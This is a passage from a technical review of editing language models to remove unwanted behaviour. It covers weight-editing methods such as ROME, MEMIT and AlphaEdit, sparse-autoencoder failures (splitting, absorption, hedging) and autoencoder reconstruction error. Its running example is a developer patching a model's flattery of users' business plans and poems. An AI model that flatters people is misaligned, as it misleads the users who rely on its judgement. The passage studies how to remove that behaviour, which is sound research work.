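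More generally, a key reflects everything the layer represents at a token, rather than the direction of a single feature. The keys of two Russian writers would therefore overlap if both contained a "Russian" feature, even in a model whose features were all perpendicular. Hu and colleagues also find more overlap in later layers than in early ones, whereas the studies of neurons and autoencoders in the previous section found the clearest signs of superposition in early layers. The two sets of studies are probably measuring different things.

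Hu and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly, and the model's confidence in unrelated facts declined until it no longer produced them. They call superposition the fundamental reason for such failures, but the experiment varied only the number of edits, not the amount of overlap. They also claim that interference must grow in proportion to the number of edits, n, but the formula doesn't imply this. The values of p average about zero, so unrelated terms would partly cancel and their sum would grow with the square root of n. If p were typically 0.01, the accumulated change would match a single intended one only after about 10,000 edits. Yet Hu and colleagues note that ROME ruins a model after dozens or hundreds of edits.

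The effect of a set of edits depends heavily on whether they are applied one after another or all at once. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads a batch of edits over several layers. The model collapsed after about 250 sequential edits but remained stable when it received 10,000 at once, although accuracy on the updated facts was lower than before editing. Applying edits together allows the calculation to take all of them into account, even though their keys overlap just as much. A sequential method that ignores earlier edits can keep disturbing them.

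### Editing in the null space

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, propose to block the leak by construction. They collect the keys of facts that the edit should not affect and find a matrix P that turns every one of those keys into zero. They then add ΔW·P to the weights in place of ΔW. For a protected key k₀,

(W + ΔW·P)k₀ = Wk₀ + ΔW(Pk₀) = Wk₀

so the output stays the same however large the edit is. (The directions that P keeps are the "null space" of the protected keys.) For a single new fact, their solution simplifies to

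ΔW·P = (v* − Wk*)(Pk*)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk*‖²)

The edit thus responds only to the part of the new key outside the span of the protected keys. The full version of the method handles batches and adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

The method worked far better than its predecessors. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Scores on six general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits. But accuracy on prompts about closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, and to 51.6% with MEMIT. On a second benchmark, zsRE, the control questions are about unrelated facts, and accuracy on them did not fall. This is what we would expect if edits mostly damage closely related facts.

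The guarantee depends on a null space that rarely exists. In a layer with m neurons, any m linearly independent protected keys span the whole space, leaving no direction perpendicular to all of them. Fang and colleagues protect 100,000 keys, several times the number of neurons in such a layer. If the protected keys are the columns of a matrix K₀, the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ measure how much of the keys lies along each direction. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and their method treats any value below 0.01 as zero.

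Pk₀ is therefore small but not zero, and its squared length, summed over all the protected keys, equals the sum of the eigenvalues that the method ignored. Lowering the cut-off reduces the leak, but it also shrinks Pk*, and with it the edit. An exact projection would prevent the leak entirely, but if the protected keys span the layer, it would also remove the whole edit.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured how much edits changed the outputs for protected keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the change grew steadily and was often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. Such changes can be measurable long before they are harmful, and performance on Fang and colleagues' general tests had held up over the same number of edits. BetaEdit restores an explicit penalty for changing protected outputs, and Liu, Liu and Li report that it still works after 10,000 edits.

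### Thousands of edits in a row

In later tests, AlphaEdit's protection failed as edits accumulated. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer over the old one only 48% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. GPT-J was back at 97.8% on the edited facts by then, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real. In their runs, the edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, which may be due to a fault in the released code or to damage that the usual scores do not detect.

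*MEMOIR* (2025) compared several methods on Llama-3 after 15,000 edits from zsRE. One of them, GRACE, keeps its corrections outside the original weights and applies each only to inputs that resemble the one it came from. The MEMOIR method itself writes each edit to a small part of an added memory. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
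| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

GRACE applies its corrections only under a strict condition, so it causes almost no side effects but misses most rewordings of the facts it has corrected. In a safety patch, those misses would mean incomplete removal. MEMOIR handles far more of the rewordings and does only slightly worse on unrelated facts, so long sequences of edits can work despite overlap in the original weights, at least when the developer can add new parameters.

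Other remedies keep the edits in the original weights. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projection as edits accumulate, because AlphaEdit's fixed projection protects the keys of earlier edits less and less. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. It still gave good answers after 20,000 edits, while AlphaEdit and other baselines often produced broken output or had lost earlier edits by then.

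Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer a different account of the collapse. They split each weight matrix into its singular directions, the independent input-output channels that make it up, and found that general ability depends heavily on the strongest of these. Random changes along the strongest directions sharply damaged Llama-3-8B, while changes of the same size along the weakest did almost no damage. As MEMIT edits accumulated, the strongest directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to where they had started, and the model's abilities collapsed as they rotated. When the researchers removed the part of each edit that touched those directions, MEMIT still made 83% of its zsRE edits successfully over a run of 10,000. This is compatible with leakage through overlap, but it suggests that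 which directions the leakage affects matters more than the total amount.

A developer who wants one patch does not need thousands of factual edits, so the danger is smaller in that respect than the collapses suggest. But flattery, unlike the Space Needle, has no single key. It can follow any business plan in any language, so a weight edit would have to cover a great many keys or respond to something they share. The natural candidate is the flattery feature. An edit that responds to its direction will also respond to each neighbouring feature in proportion to how much the two overlap, so the developer needs to have found the right direction.

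## Do sparse autoencoders find the units that an edit needs?

Steering with a sparse autoencoder's latent requires only the right direction dᵢ, but ablation subtracts zᵢdᵢ, so it also requires the right value zᵢ. Training can get either wrong in several known ways, and each error damages an edit differently. Most of these errors appear even when the model's features are perpendicular, so they are evidence of flaws in current sparse autoencoders more than of a problem with how models store features.

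### One feature, many latents

A large dictionary often splits a feature across several latents where a smaller one uses a single latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one latent was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Ablating only the lowercase latent would leave the "starts with L" feature in place for "London". Ablating both fixes this, and both are easy to find.

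To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. An extra latent counts as part of the split if it raises the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. This works well for first letters because anyone can label them. To do the same for flattery, a developer would need a large, varied set of labelled examples.

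Some splits are much harder to reassemble. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". To predict the right answer, "Mary", the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. SAEs trained on such sentences regularly spread this two-valued property over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small subset of sentences that had nothing obvious in common. The splits were more alike across training runs and datasets than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain them.

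Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They drew points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with random noise in every direction. The natural dictionary has two latents, one for each cluster. They compared the best such dictionary with a dictionary of 1,000 latents, with directions drawn at random from a scaled copy of the data. The larger dictionary had the lower training loss at every strength of the sparsity penalty they tested, and more data would not change that.

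The size of the noise helps explain the preference for 1,000 latents. In this setup μ has a squared length of 4, while the noise has an average squared length of 100. Two latents along μ and −μ can therefore account for at most about 5% of the total average squared length. The rest is noise, which a thousand latents can partly capture. Because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, including the noise, a large dictionary may use many latents to represent the scatter around a feature.

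Splitting makes edits larger. To change one attribute of a sentence, Makelov and colleagues took a second sentence that differed only in that attribute. They then searched for the latents whose removal or addition would bring the first activation closest to the second. With SAEs trained on this kind of sentence, changing two to six latents could switch the position of the repeated name and, to a small extent, the identity of the other name. With SAEs trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often took 32 latents or more, and the latents removed sometimes made up nearly the whole rebuilt activation. An edit that replaces almost everything is hardly surgical. (These were small SAEs that had not been tuned exhaustively, and in some of them most latents were never active.)

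### Latents with exceptions

Absorption is a worse problem because it is harder to notice. Suppose a model has a feature "starts with S", with direction w₁, and a feature for the word "short", with direction w₂. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one. Since "short" starts with S, the second feature never occurs without the first. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with these encoder and decoder directions, where δ is a number between 0 and 1:

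a₁ = w₁ − δw₂,  d₁ = w₁

a₂ = w₂,  d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

On an S-word other than "short", the activation is w₁. The first latent is then 1, the second is 0, and the SAE rebuilds w₁ exactly. On "short" the activation is w₁ + w₂, so the first latent is 1 − δ and the second is 1. The SAE rebuilds

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂,

which is again exact. Reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is, but the sparsity penalty depends on δ. If both features occur with probability p₁₁, and the first occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the latents' average total is

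p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

This falls as δ rises, so training pushes δ towards 1. When δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", and the "short" latent represents both features.

The same thing happened when Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the most common one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair, even though the data contained no superposition and the SAE had enough latents.

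The formulas also show that absorption can make an edit remove too little or too much. With δ = 1, ablating the first latent removes "starts with S" from other words but leaves "short" unchanged, so the removal is incomplete. Ablating the second latent to remove only "short" subtracts w₁ + w₂, which has the side effect of removing "starts with S" as well. Ablating both latents fixes the incomplete removal but not the side effect.

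The direction d₁ is still exactly right. An editor could ignore z₁, measure the feature as h · d₁, and subtract (h · d₁)d₁. If the features are perpendicular, this removes "starts with S" from every word and leaves "short" unchanged. But h · d₁ is a plain linear reading, so in a crowded layer it picks up interference that the SAE's encoder might have filtered out. The case for ablation in the previous section was that it acts only when the feature is present. Absorption undermines that case because it makes the latent an unreliable detector.

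In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent, number 6510, that seemed to detect "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which was active on variants of "short", had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

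They then asked the model for the word's first letter and compared its score for S with its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the difference far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the effect was no longer significant. A cosine of 0.12 is 1.4% of a direction's squared length, so a tiny part of the latent was responsible for its effect on spelling. Someone who looked at the examples that activate latent 1085 would reasonably label it "short" and would not expect editing it to affect spelling.

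Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The researchers counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated, so they probably missed milder cases. In their artificial data, when the more common feature varied in strength, its latent often stayed active at a fraction of its proper value. Ablating that latent would then remove only part of the feature.

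First letters are convenient for research, but many features that matter for safety have the same structure. Flattering someone's poem is a kind of flattery, so a latent for flattery about poems could absorb the general flattery feature. A patch that ablated the main flattery latent would then work on business plans but fail on poems, and a developer who tested it only on business plans would miss the failure.

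A latent can also fail as a detector because of superposition itself. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, some of them as opposite pairs with w₂ = −w₁. A latent that points along w₁ lies on the same line as w₂, so a score that ignores sign counts it as a match for both features. But the second feature gives the latent a negative input, which ReLU turns into zero. Ablating the latent then does nothing to the second feature, although steering along the same line still changes it. The matching latent was never active when the feature was present for 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 in a badly trained one. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small and found matching latents for only seven. One of those seven latents had this fault, but the sample is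 too small to show how common it is in real models.

### Two features in one latent

Absorption occurs when the dictionary has a latent for each of the features involved. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) finds that a dictionary with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together. In the paper's simplest experiment, an SAE had one latent for two perpendicular features. The first feature occurred a quarter of the time, and the second occurred only with the first, in a fifth of those cases. The latent should have represented only the first feature, but it learned a mixture with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.

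Minimizing the squared error determines the size of the mixture. If the latent has unit direction l and activity l · h, the remaining error is ‖h‖² − (l · h)². A latent that points along w₁ leaves an average error of 0.05. Tilting it until its w₂ component is 0.24 times its w₁ component reduces the average error to about 0.038, the lowest possible.

Suppose an editor ablates this latent on an input where only the first feature is present. The edit subtracts about 0.95w₁ + 0.22w₂ and leaves 0.05w₁ − 0.22w₂. This pushes the second feature below zero, even though it was absent and its direction is perpendicular to the first feature's. Steering with the latent would also affect the second feature, because hedging corrupts the latent's direction as well as its activity.

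Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy. If two features are only positively correlated, a narrow SAE may merge them, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent it. If they are negatively correlated, the latent for the first also includes a negative component of the second, and a stronger penalty does not prevent this. When the two features were independent, the latent represented the first one correctly.

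To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift as it lost that part. They compared the shift along the new latents' directions with the shift along random ones. Hedging was much stronger in narrow SAEs, but it occurred in all the SAEs they tested, which were trained on Gemma-2-2B and had between 128 and 65,536 latents. In one case they added a single latent, which became active on references to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent whose direction lost the largest component along the new one tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to stylesheets.

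The editor therefore cannot solve the problem by choosing a different size, because a wider dictionary hedges less but splits and absorbs more.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and coauthors introduced in 2025. It trains nested groups of latents, from the first few up to the full dictionary, so that each group can reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group tends to learn general features. Training penalizes a general latent in this group for failing to fire where a more specific latent outside it does, because the group's own reconstruction would then be worse.

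Chanin and colleagues point out that the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. The method therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the researchers adjusted how much the inner groups counted in training. With one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the errors nearly cancel, and the SAE came close to the true features.

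The researchers next tried this on Gemma-2-2B with five nested groups, the largest with 32,768 latents. Results on several tests were best when each group was weighted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. An SAE trained this way beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, while absorption stayed low. But one weight per group cannot cancel the errors for every pair of features, and the researchers expect both problems to remain.

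Most of these tests came from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. Two are especially relevant to editing, since they ablate latents chosen for one concept and check how classifiers respond. One gave the best results at a weight of around 0.75, while the other gave the best results at higher weights. Chanin and colleagues say that the two tests should measure the same thing and that they do not fully understand why the results differ. Someone choosing a dictionary for an edit would therefore choose differently depending on which test they used.

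### Is there one right dictionary?

There are reasons to doubt that SAEs are converging on a single correct list of a model's features. Such a list would let developers measure how far a given dictionary was from correct. Bussmann and coauthors trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Ablating the "Einstein" latent would therefore subtract some of each part, including any that the editor wanted to keep.

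*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites two more results from 2025. Leask and coauthors concluded that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis", a standard set of basic parts. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. Two developers could therefore follow the same procedure on the same model and end up with different patches.

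Differences between two dictionaries' latents would matter less if groups of those latents spanned the same small subspace of activation space. Removing the whole subspace would then be the same edit with either dictionary, even if no single latent matched. Dictionaries also seem to share some features, since many of those that Peng and colleagues found persisted across dictionary sizes, although they worked with embedding models. An edit to a group of latents may therefore be more reproducible than an edit to one.

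Groups of latents are also the natural unit for features that do not have a single direction, which Engels and coauthors have found in language models. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle in a plane. A dictionary could cover the circle with seven latents, or with twenty that each respond to part of it. Ablating one latent would leave most of the circle intact. To stop the model from representing the day, an editor would have to remove the whole plane, and could not learn this from any single latent's description.

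### Comparisons with random dictionaries

A dictionary that scores well on the usual tests may not have found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues first checked this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a latent at a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9% of the features.

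When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. That is discouraging for a developer who wants to patch a rare behaviour. The test is demanding, though, because it has only five dimensions for each active feature. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has about 14, if its number of active features is close to the 160 active latents in the dictionaries described next.

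In real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. In one kind they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another they let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In a third they fixed the encoder directions instead. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

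| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also described latents and then predicted from each description which texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values. A sensible description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent matches a feature of the model.

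The editing score comes from a test called RAVEL. The experimenters replace the values of some latents on the word "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

An edit that changed nothing would therefore score about 0.5, since all the other facts would survive. The result for one of the random dictionaries for Llama-3-8B confirms this. It explained none of the variance and its probe did no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for its trained counterpart. If 0.5 is the baseline, the trained SAE in the table gained 0.22 and the one with fixed random directions gained only 0.05, so fixed random directions were much worse for editing than they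 appear from the raw scores.

The dictionary that stayed near its random start matched the trained one, but its directions were less random than its name implies. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has almost no chance of containing an exact match for a given feature, but a partial match may be enough. The random part of the direction would barely overlap with most other features, so by the arithmetic of the previous section it might do little harm. The editing score was still 0.68 when they required a cosine of at least 0.95 to the starting point, which limits the cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.31.

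RAVEL also lets experimenters use training to select a set of latents, so a high score does not mean that any single latent is a good target for an edit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not reject SAEs themselves.

Makelov and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on GPT-2 Small, in which an edit could change only a few latents. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did much better than SAEs trained on the same sentences with random decoder directions, so learning the decoder directions helped with editing. But the SAEs with random directions did about as well as SAEs trained on general web text, which are the kind a developer would normally start with when looking for a patch that works everywhere.

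### Are activations the right thing to decompose?

The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that usable units exist. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand for the task with the two names. To get a direction for "the answer is Mary", they averaged the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracted the overall average. They could change an attribute by subtracting one direction and adding another. For every attribute and at every stage of the computation they tested, the edited model gave the same answer more than 80% of the time as a model with the correct activations swapped in.

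GPT-2 Small evidently holds these attributes in a form that a small edit can change, so the general SAEs' failure to isolate them was a limitation of the SAEs. The edits' success is limited because the researchers knew in advance which attributes mattered and tested the edits on only one type of sentence, without checking their effect on other text.

Even SAEs trained for the task missed some of the attributes. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents at a point in the computation where the activation holds both names and both affect the answer. The SAEs often found a latent for every name when it was the answer, but for at most 22 of the 216 names when it was the repeated name. The repeated name's directions were slightly shorter than the answer's, and when the researchers artificially weakened the answer's directions, more latents for the repeated name appeared. SAEs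 tend to learn latents for whatever takes up more of the activation, which may not be what matters most for the model's behaviour.

More fundamentally, activations may be the wrong thing to decompose. They reflect patterns in the text as well as the model's computation, and an SAE cannot separate the two. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and coauthors, who found that SAEs produce features even from transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so these features must come from its input and architecture. Makelov and colleagues mention a related debate over whether SAEs find the parts a model computes with or only clusters of similar examples.

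If SAEs mostly find clusters, even a perfect dictionary of the activations, with no absorption or hedging, could list units that later layers do not use separately. Ablating one of these units might still change the model's behaviour, because later layers take the whole activation as input, but the change may not correspond to any single thing the model does. Better SAEs would not fix this, which is one reason some researchers want to decompose a model's weights instead. This objection would apply even without superposition, if every feature had its own dimension.

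## What do sparse autoencoders leave out, and does an edit miss it?

Even a dictionary free of splitting, absorption and hedging would fail to reconstruct part of most activations. This part is the error e, which, according to premise 3 of the objection, an edit to the latents cannot change. The error is large in current dictionaries, but its size is weak evidence of how much any one behaviour depends on it.

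### Three measurements with one name

Researchers use "dark matter" for at least three quantities, which Shi and colleagues distinguish. The most common is the fraction of variance unexplained, the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Templeton and coauthors reported in 2024 that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

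In a 2025 report on circuit tracing, Ameisen and coauthors followed influence through an 18-layer model from the input tokens to the output. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what a layer computes. Weighted by strength, 61% of the paths ran through latents alone, and the rest passed through at least one error term. This figure depends heavily on path length. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% of the paths avoided errors, although a score for individual steps was nearly the same (0.78, against 0.80). The average path had 3.7 steps instead of 2.3. If those scores were each step's independent chance of avoiding an error, about 40% and 60% of the paths would avoid errors, so path length can account for almost the whole difference.

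Some researchers instead count how many prompts they can explain. In 2025, Lindsey and coauthors judged that such graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they said this share was hard to quantify precisely. An explanation can fail because the graph is too tangled to follow, even if little of it runs through errors. The three numbers can't be converted into one another, and none of them measures the chance that an edit will miss its target.

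Even the share of variance explained can be misleading when a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) examined such models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, standard SAEs left 12–33% of this remaining variance unexplained. If an SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly and that direction holds a share s of the variance, the unexplained fraction elsewhere is 1/(1 − s) times the unexplained fraction of the total, a factor of about 890 for Qwen.

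### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error e a linear formula can predict from h. A complicated enough formula could predict all of it, because the SAE computes its reconstruction from h, but a linear one should work only for some kinds of error. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a legal-text feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. Whatever the feature adds to h then ends up in e, and projecting h onto the feature's direction predicts that contribution exactly. A linear formula would mostly fail to predict errors that come from the SAE's nonlinear encoder.

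They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs find easier. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest, using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions of the error vector had an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. (Engels and colleagues summarise this as "about half" of the error, but Shi and colleagues point out that an R² averaged over coordinates is not automatically a share of the total variance.)

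A second regression predicted only the squared length of e, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. A linear formula can predict a squared length if the error consists of missing features in perpendicular unit directions wᵢ, each either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length is then the sum of sᵢ² over the features present, which equals the dot product of e with the fixed vector Σ sᵢwᵢ. One would therefore expect good predictions of length if much of the error consists of features that the dictionary has not learned.

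SAEs of different sizes also reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicts a larger SAE's error well. So if a bad behaviour occurs in contexts that a small SAE reconstructs poorly, a developer cannot count on a larger one to reconstruct them well.

As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active latents in the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely. They then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the unpredictable part, whose latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer unlearned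 features.

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features not yet learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and mistakes the SAE itself introduces. They suspect the unpredictable part is mostly these mistakes. To check, they treated one SAE's reconstructions as real activations and added known amounts of noise before or after a second pass through the SAE. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts tracked the two kinds of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. A similar test with random feature directions did not work as expected, so the method may depend on structure they do not yet understand.

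If they are right, the most persistent part of the dark matter reflects the SAE more than the network. It could still cause problems for an editor, because when an SAE underestimates a feature's strength, the missing strength ends up in e.

### Is there a floor?

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained fraction of variance to a curve in the dictionary's width n:

0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

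At one million latents, n^−0.317 is about 0.0125, so the second term is 0.034 and the total is 0.22. At one billion latents, the total would be 0.19. On this curve, a dictionary a thousand times wider would explain only three more percentage points of the variance, and nearly a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained at any width.

The constant 0.186 comes from extrapolating the curve beyond the dictionary sizes that were trained. A curve that kept falling very slowly could look much the same over the measured range. The fit also covers only one layer and one family of SAEs, with about 60 latents active per token, and the unpredictable error falls when more latents are allowed to be active. The training data also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B only on clinical text. On clinical text, these SAEs left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, and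 less of it was linearly predictable, so some of the usual dark matter consists of features that a more specialized dictionary can learn.

Some of the error also follows from the training objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions on what the best possible dictionary can leave in its error. A simple case shows how this happens. The objective in Dorrell's analysis is the squared error plus 2λ times the total activity of the latents. If a feature has strength f and a latent already points in exactly the right direction, training minimises

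(f − z)² + 2λz,

which gives z = f − λ, or zero if f is below λ. The SAE therefore leaves λ of every such feature in the error and ignores weaker features completely, even if all the directions are perpendicular. Newer SAEs that limit the number of active latents, instead of penalising their size, are less prone to this shrinkage.

Shi and colleagues find no argument that superposition also sets an error floor. The bound on total overlap applies to directions in the network and to linear readouts, whereas an SAE's encoder is nonlinear. The bound also depends on how many features the network has, which is not the same as the number of latents a researcher chooses. Gao and coauthors, who found a similar constant in their own fits, suspected an unstructured component in the activations, because error on pure random noise barely fell as they widened the dictionary. Such a component would be a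 real property of the network, but not overlap between features.

### What an edit does with the error

An ablation that subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the original activation keeps the error, whereas one that passes on the SAE's reconstruction without latent i discards it:

h′ = h − e − zᵢdᵢ

Suppose flattery, politeness and legal text are features with perpendicular directions. The SAE measures flattery of strength 10 as 8, measures politeness correctly, and has no latent for legal text. The developers ablate the flattery latent on two replies about a contract, only one of which is flattering.

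| Activation | Flattery | Politeness | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply, original | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Edited, error discarded | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Edited, error kept | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Plain reply, original | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Edited, error discarded | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Edited, error kept | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Discarding the error removes all of the flattery, but it also removes the legal feature from both replies, so the edit changes text with no flattery in it. Keeping the error avoids this but leaves flattery of strength 2, enough to activate a later neuron with a threshold of 1, though not one with a threshold of 3. In the flattering reply, the error makes up about 10% of the activation's squared length, which would be a fairly good result for variance explained.

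The developers could subtract 1.25 times the latent's contribution to remove the remaining flattery. This works if the SAE always underestimates flattery by the same proportion, but on an input where the SAE correctly measures the feature at 10, the edit would subtract 12.5 and push it to −2.5.

The example also shows how experimenters can overestimate what a latent does. If they discard the error, flattery disappears completely, and they may attribute all of it to the latent. A fair test compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, then repeats the edit with the error kept.

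*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It used latents to bring back concepts that had been erased from an image generator. The experimenters retrained one of their four dictionaries for different lengths of time, from 300 to 50,000 steps, and the resulting versions explained from 47% to 78% of the variance. When they kept the error, the success rate stayed between 0.77 and 0.89, with no clear trend. When they discarded it, the rate was 0.36 with the worst version and tended to rise as the dictionary improved. Keeping the error can therefore make up for a poor reconstruction. But these edits added concepts, so they don't test the risk that part of the target stays behind in the error, which arises only when an edit is meant to remove a concept.

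### Does behaviour depend on the missing part?

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found evidence for both sides. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and looked for the latents that help it match verbs to subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". To test a candidate circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of it, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

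The errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. A critic can fairly conclude that the latents don't contain everything the model needs for this task.

Marks and colleagues then ran the reverse test, which is closer to what a patch does. They ablated parts of the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Ablating only a few parts eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. Getting the same result with neurons meant ablating hundreds. So the error terms were necessary for the behaviour but could not sustain it without those few parts. The second fact matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour. The evidence is limited to a very small model and a grammatical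 task with short, uniform sentences, where an edit is less likely to miss part of the behaviour than it would be with flattery.

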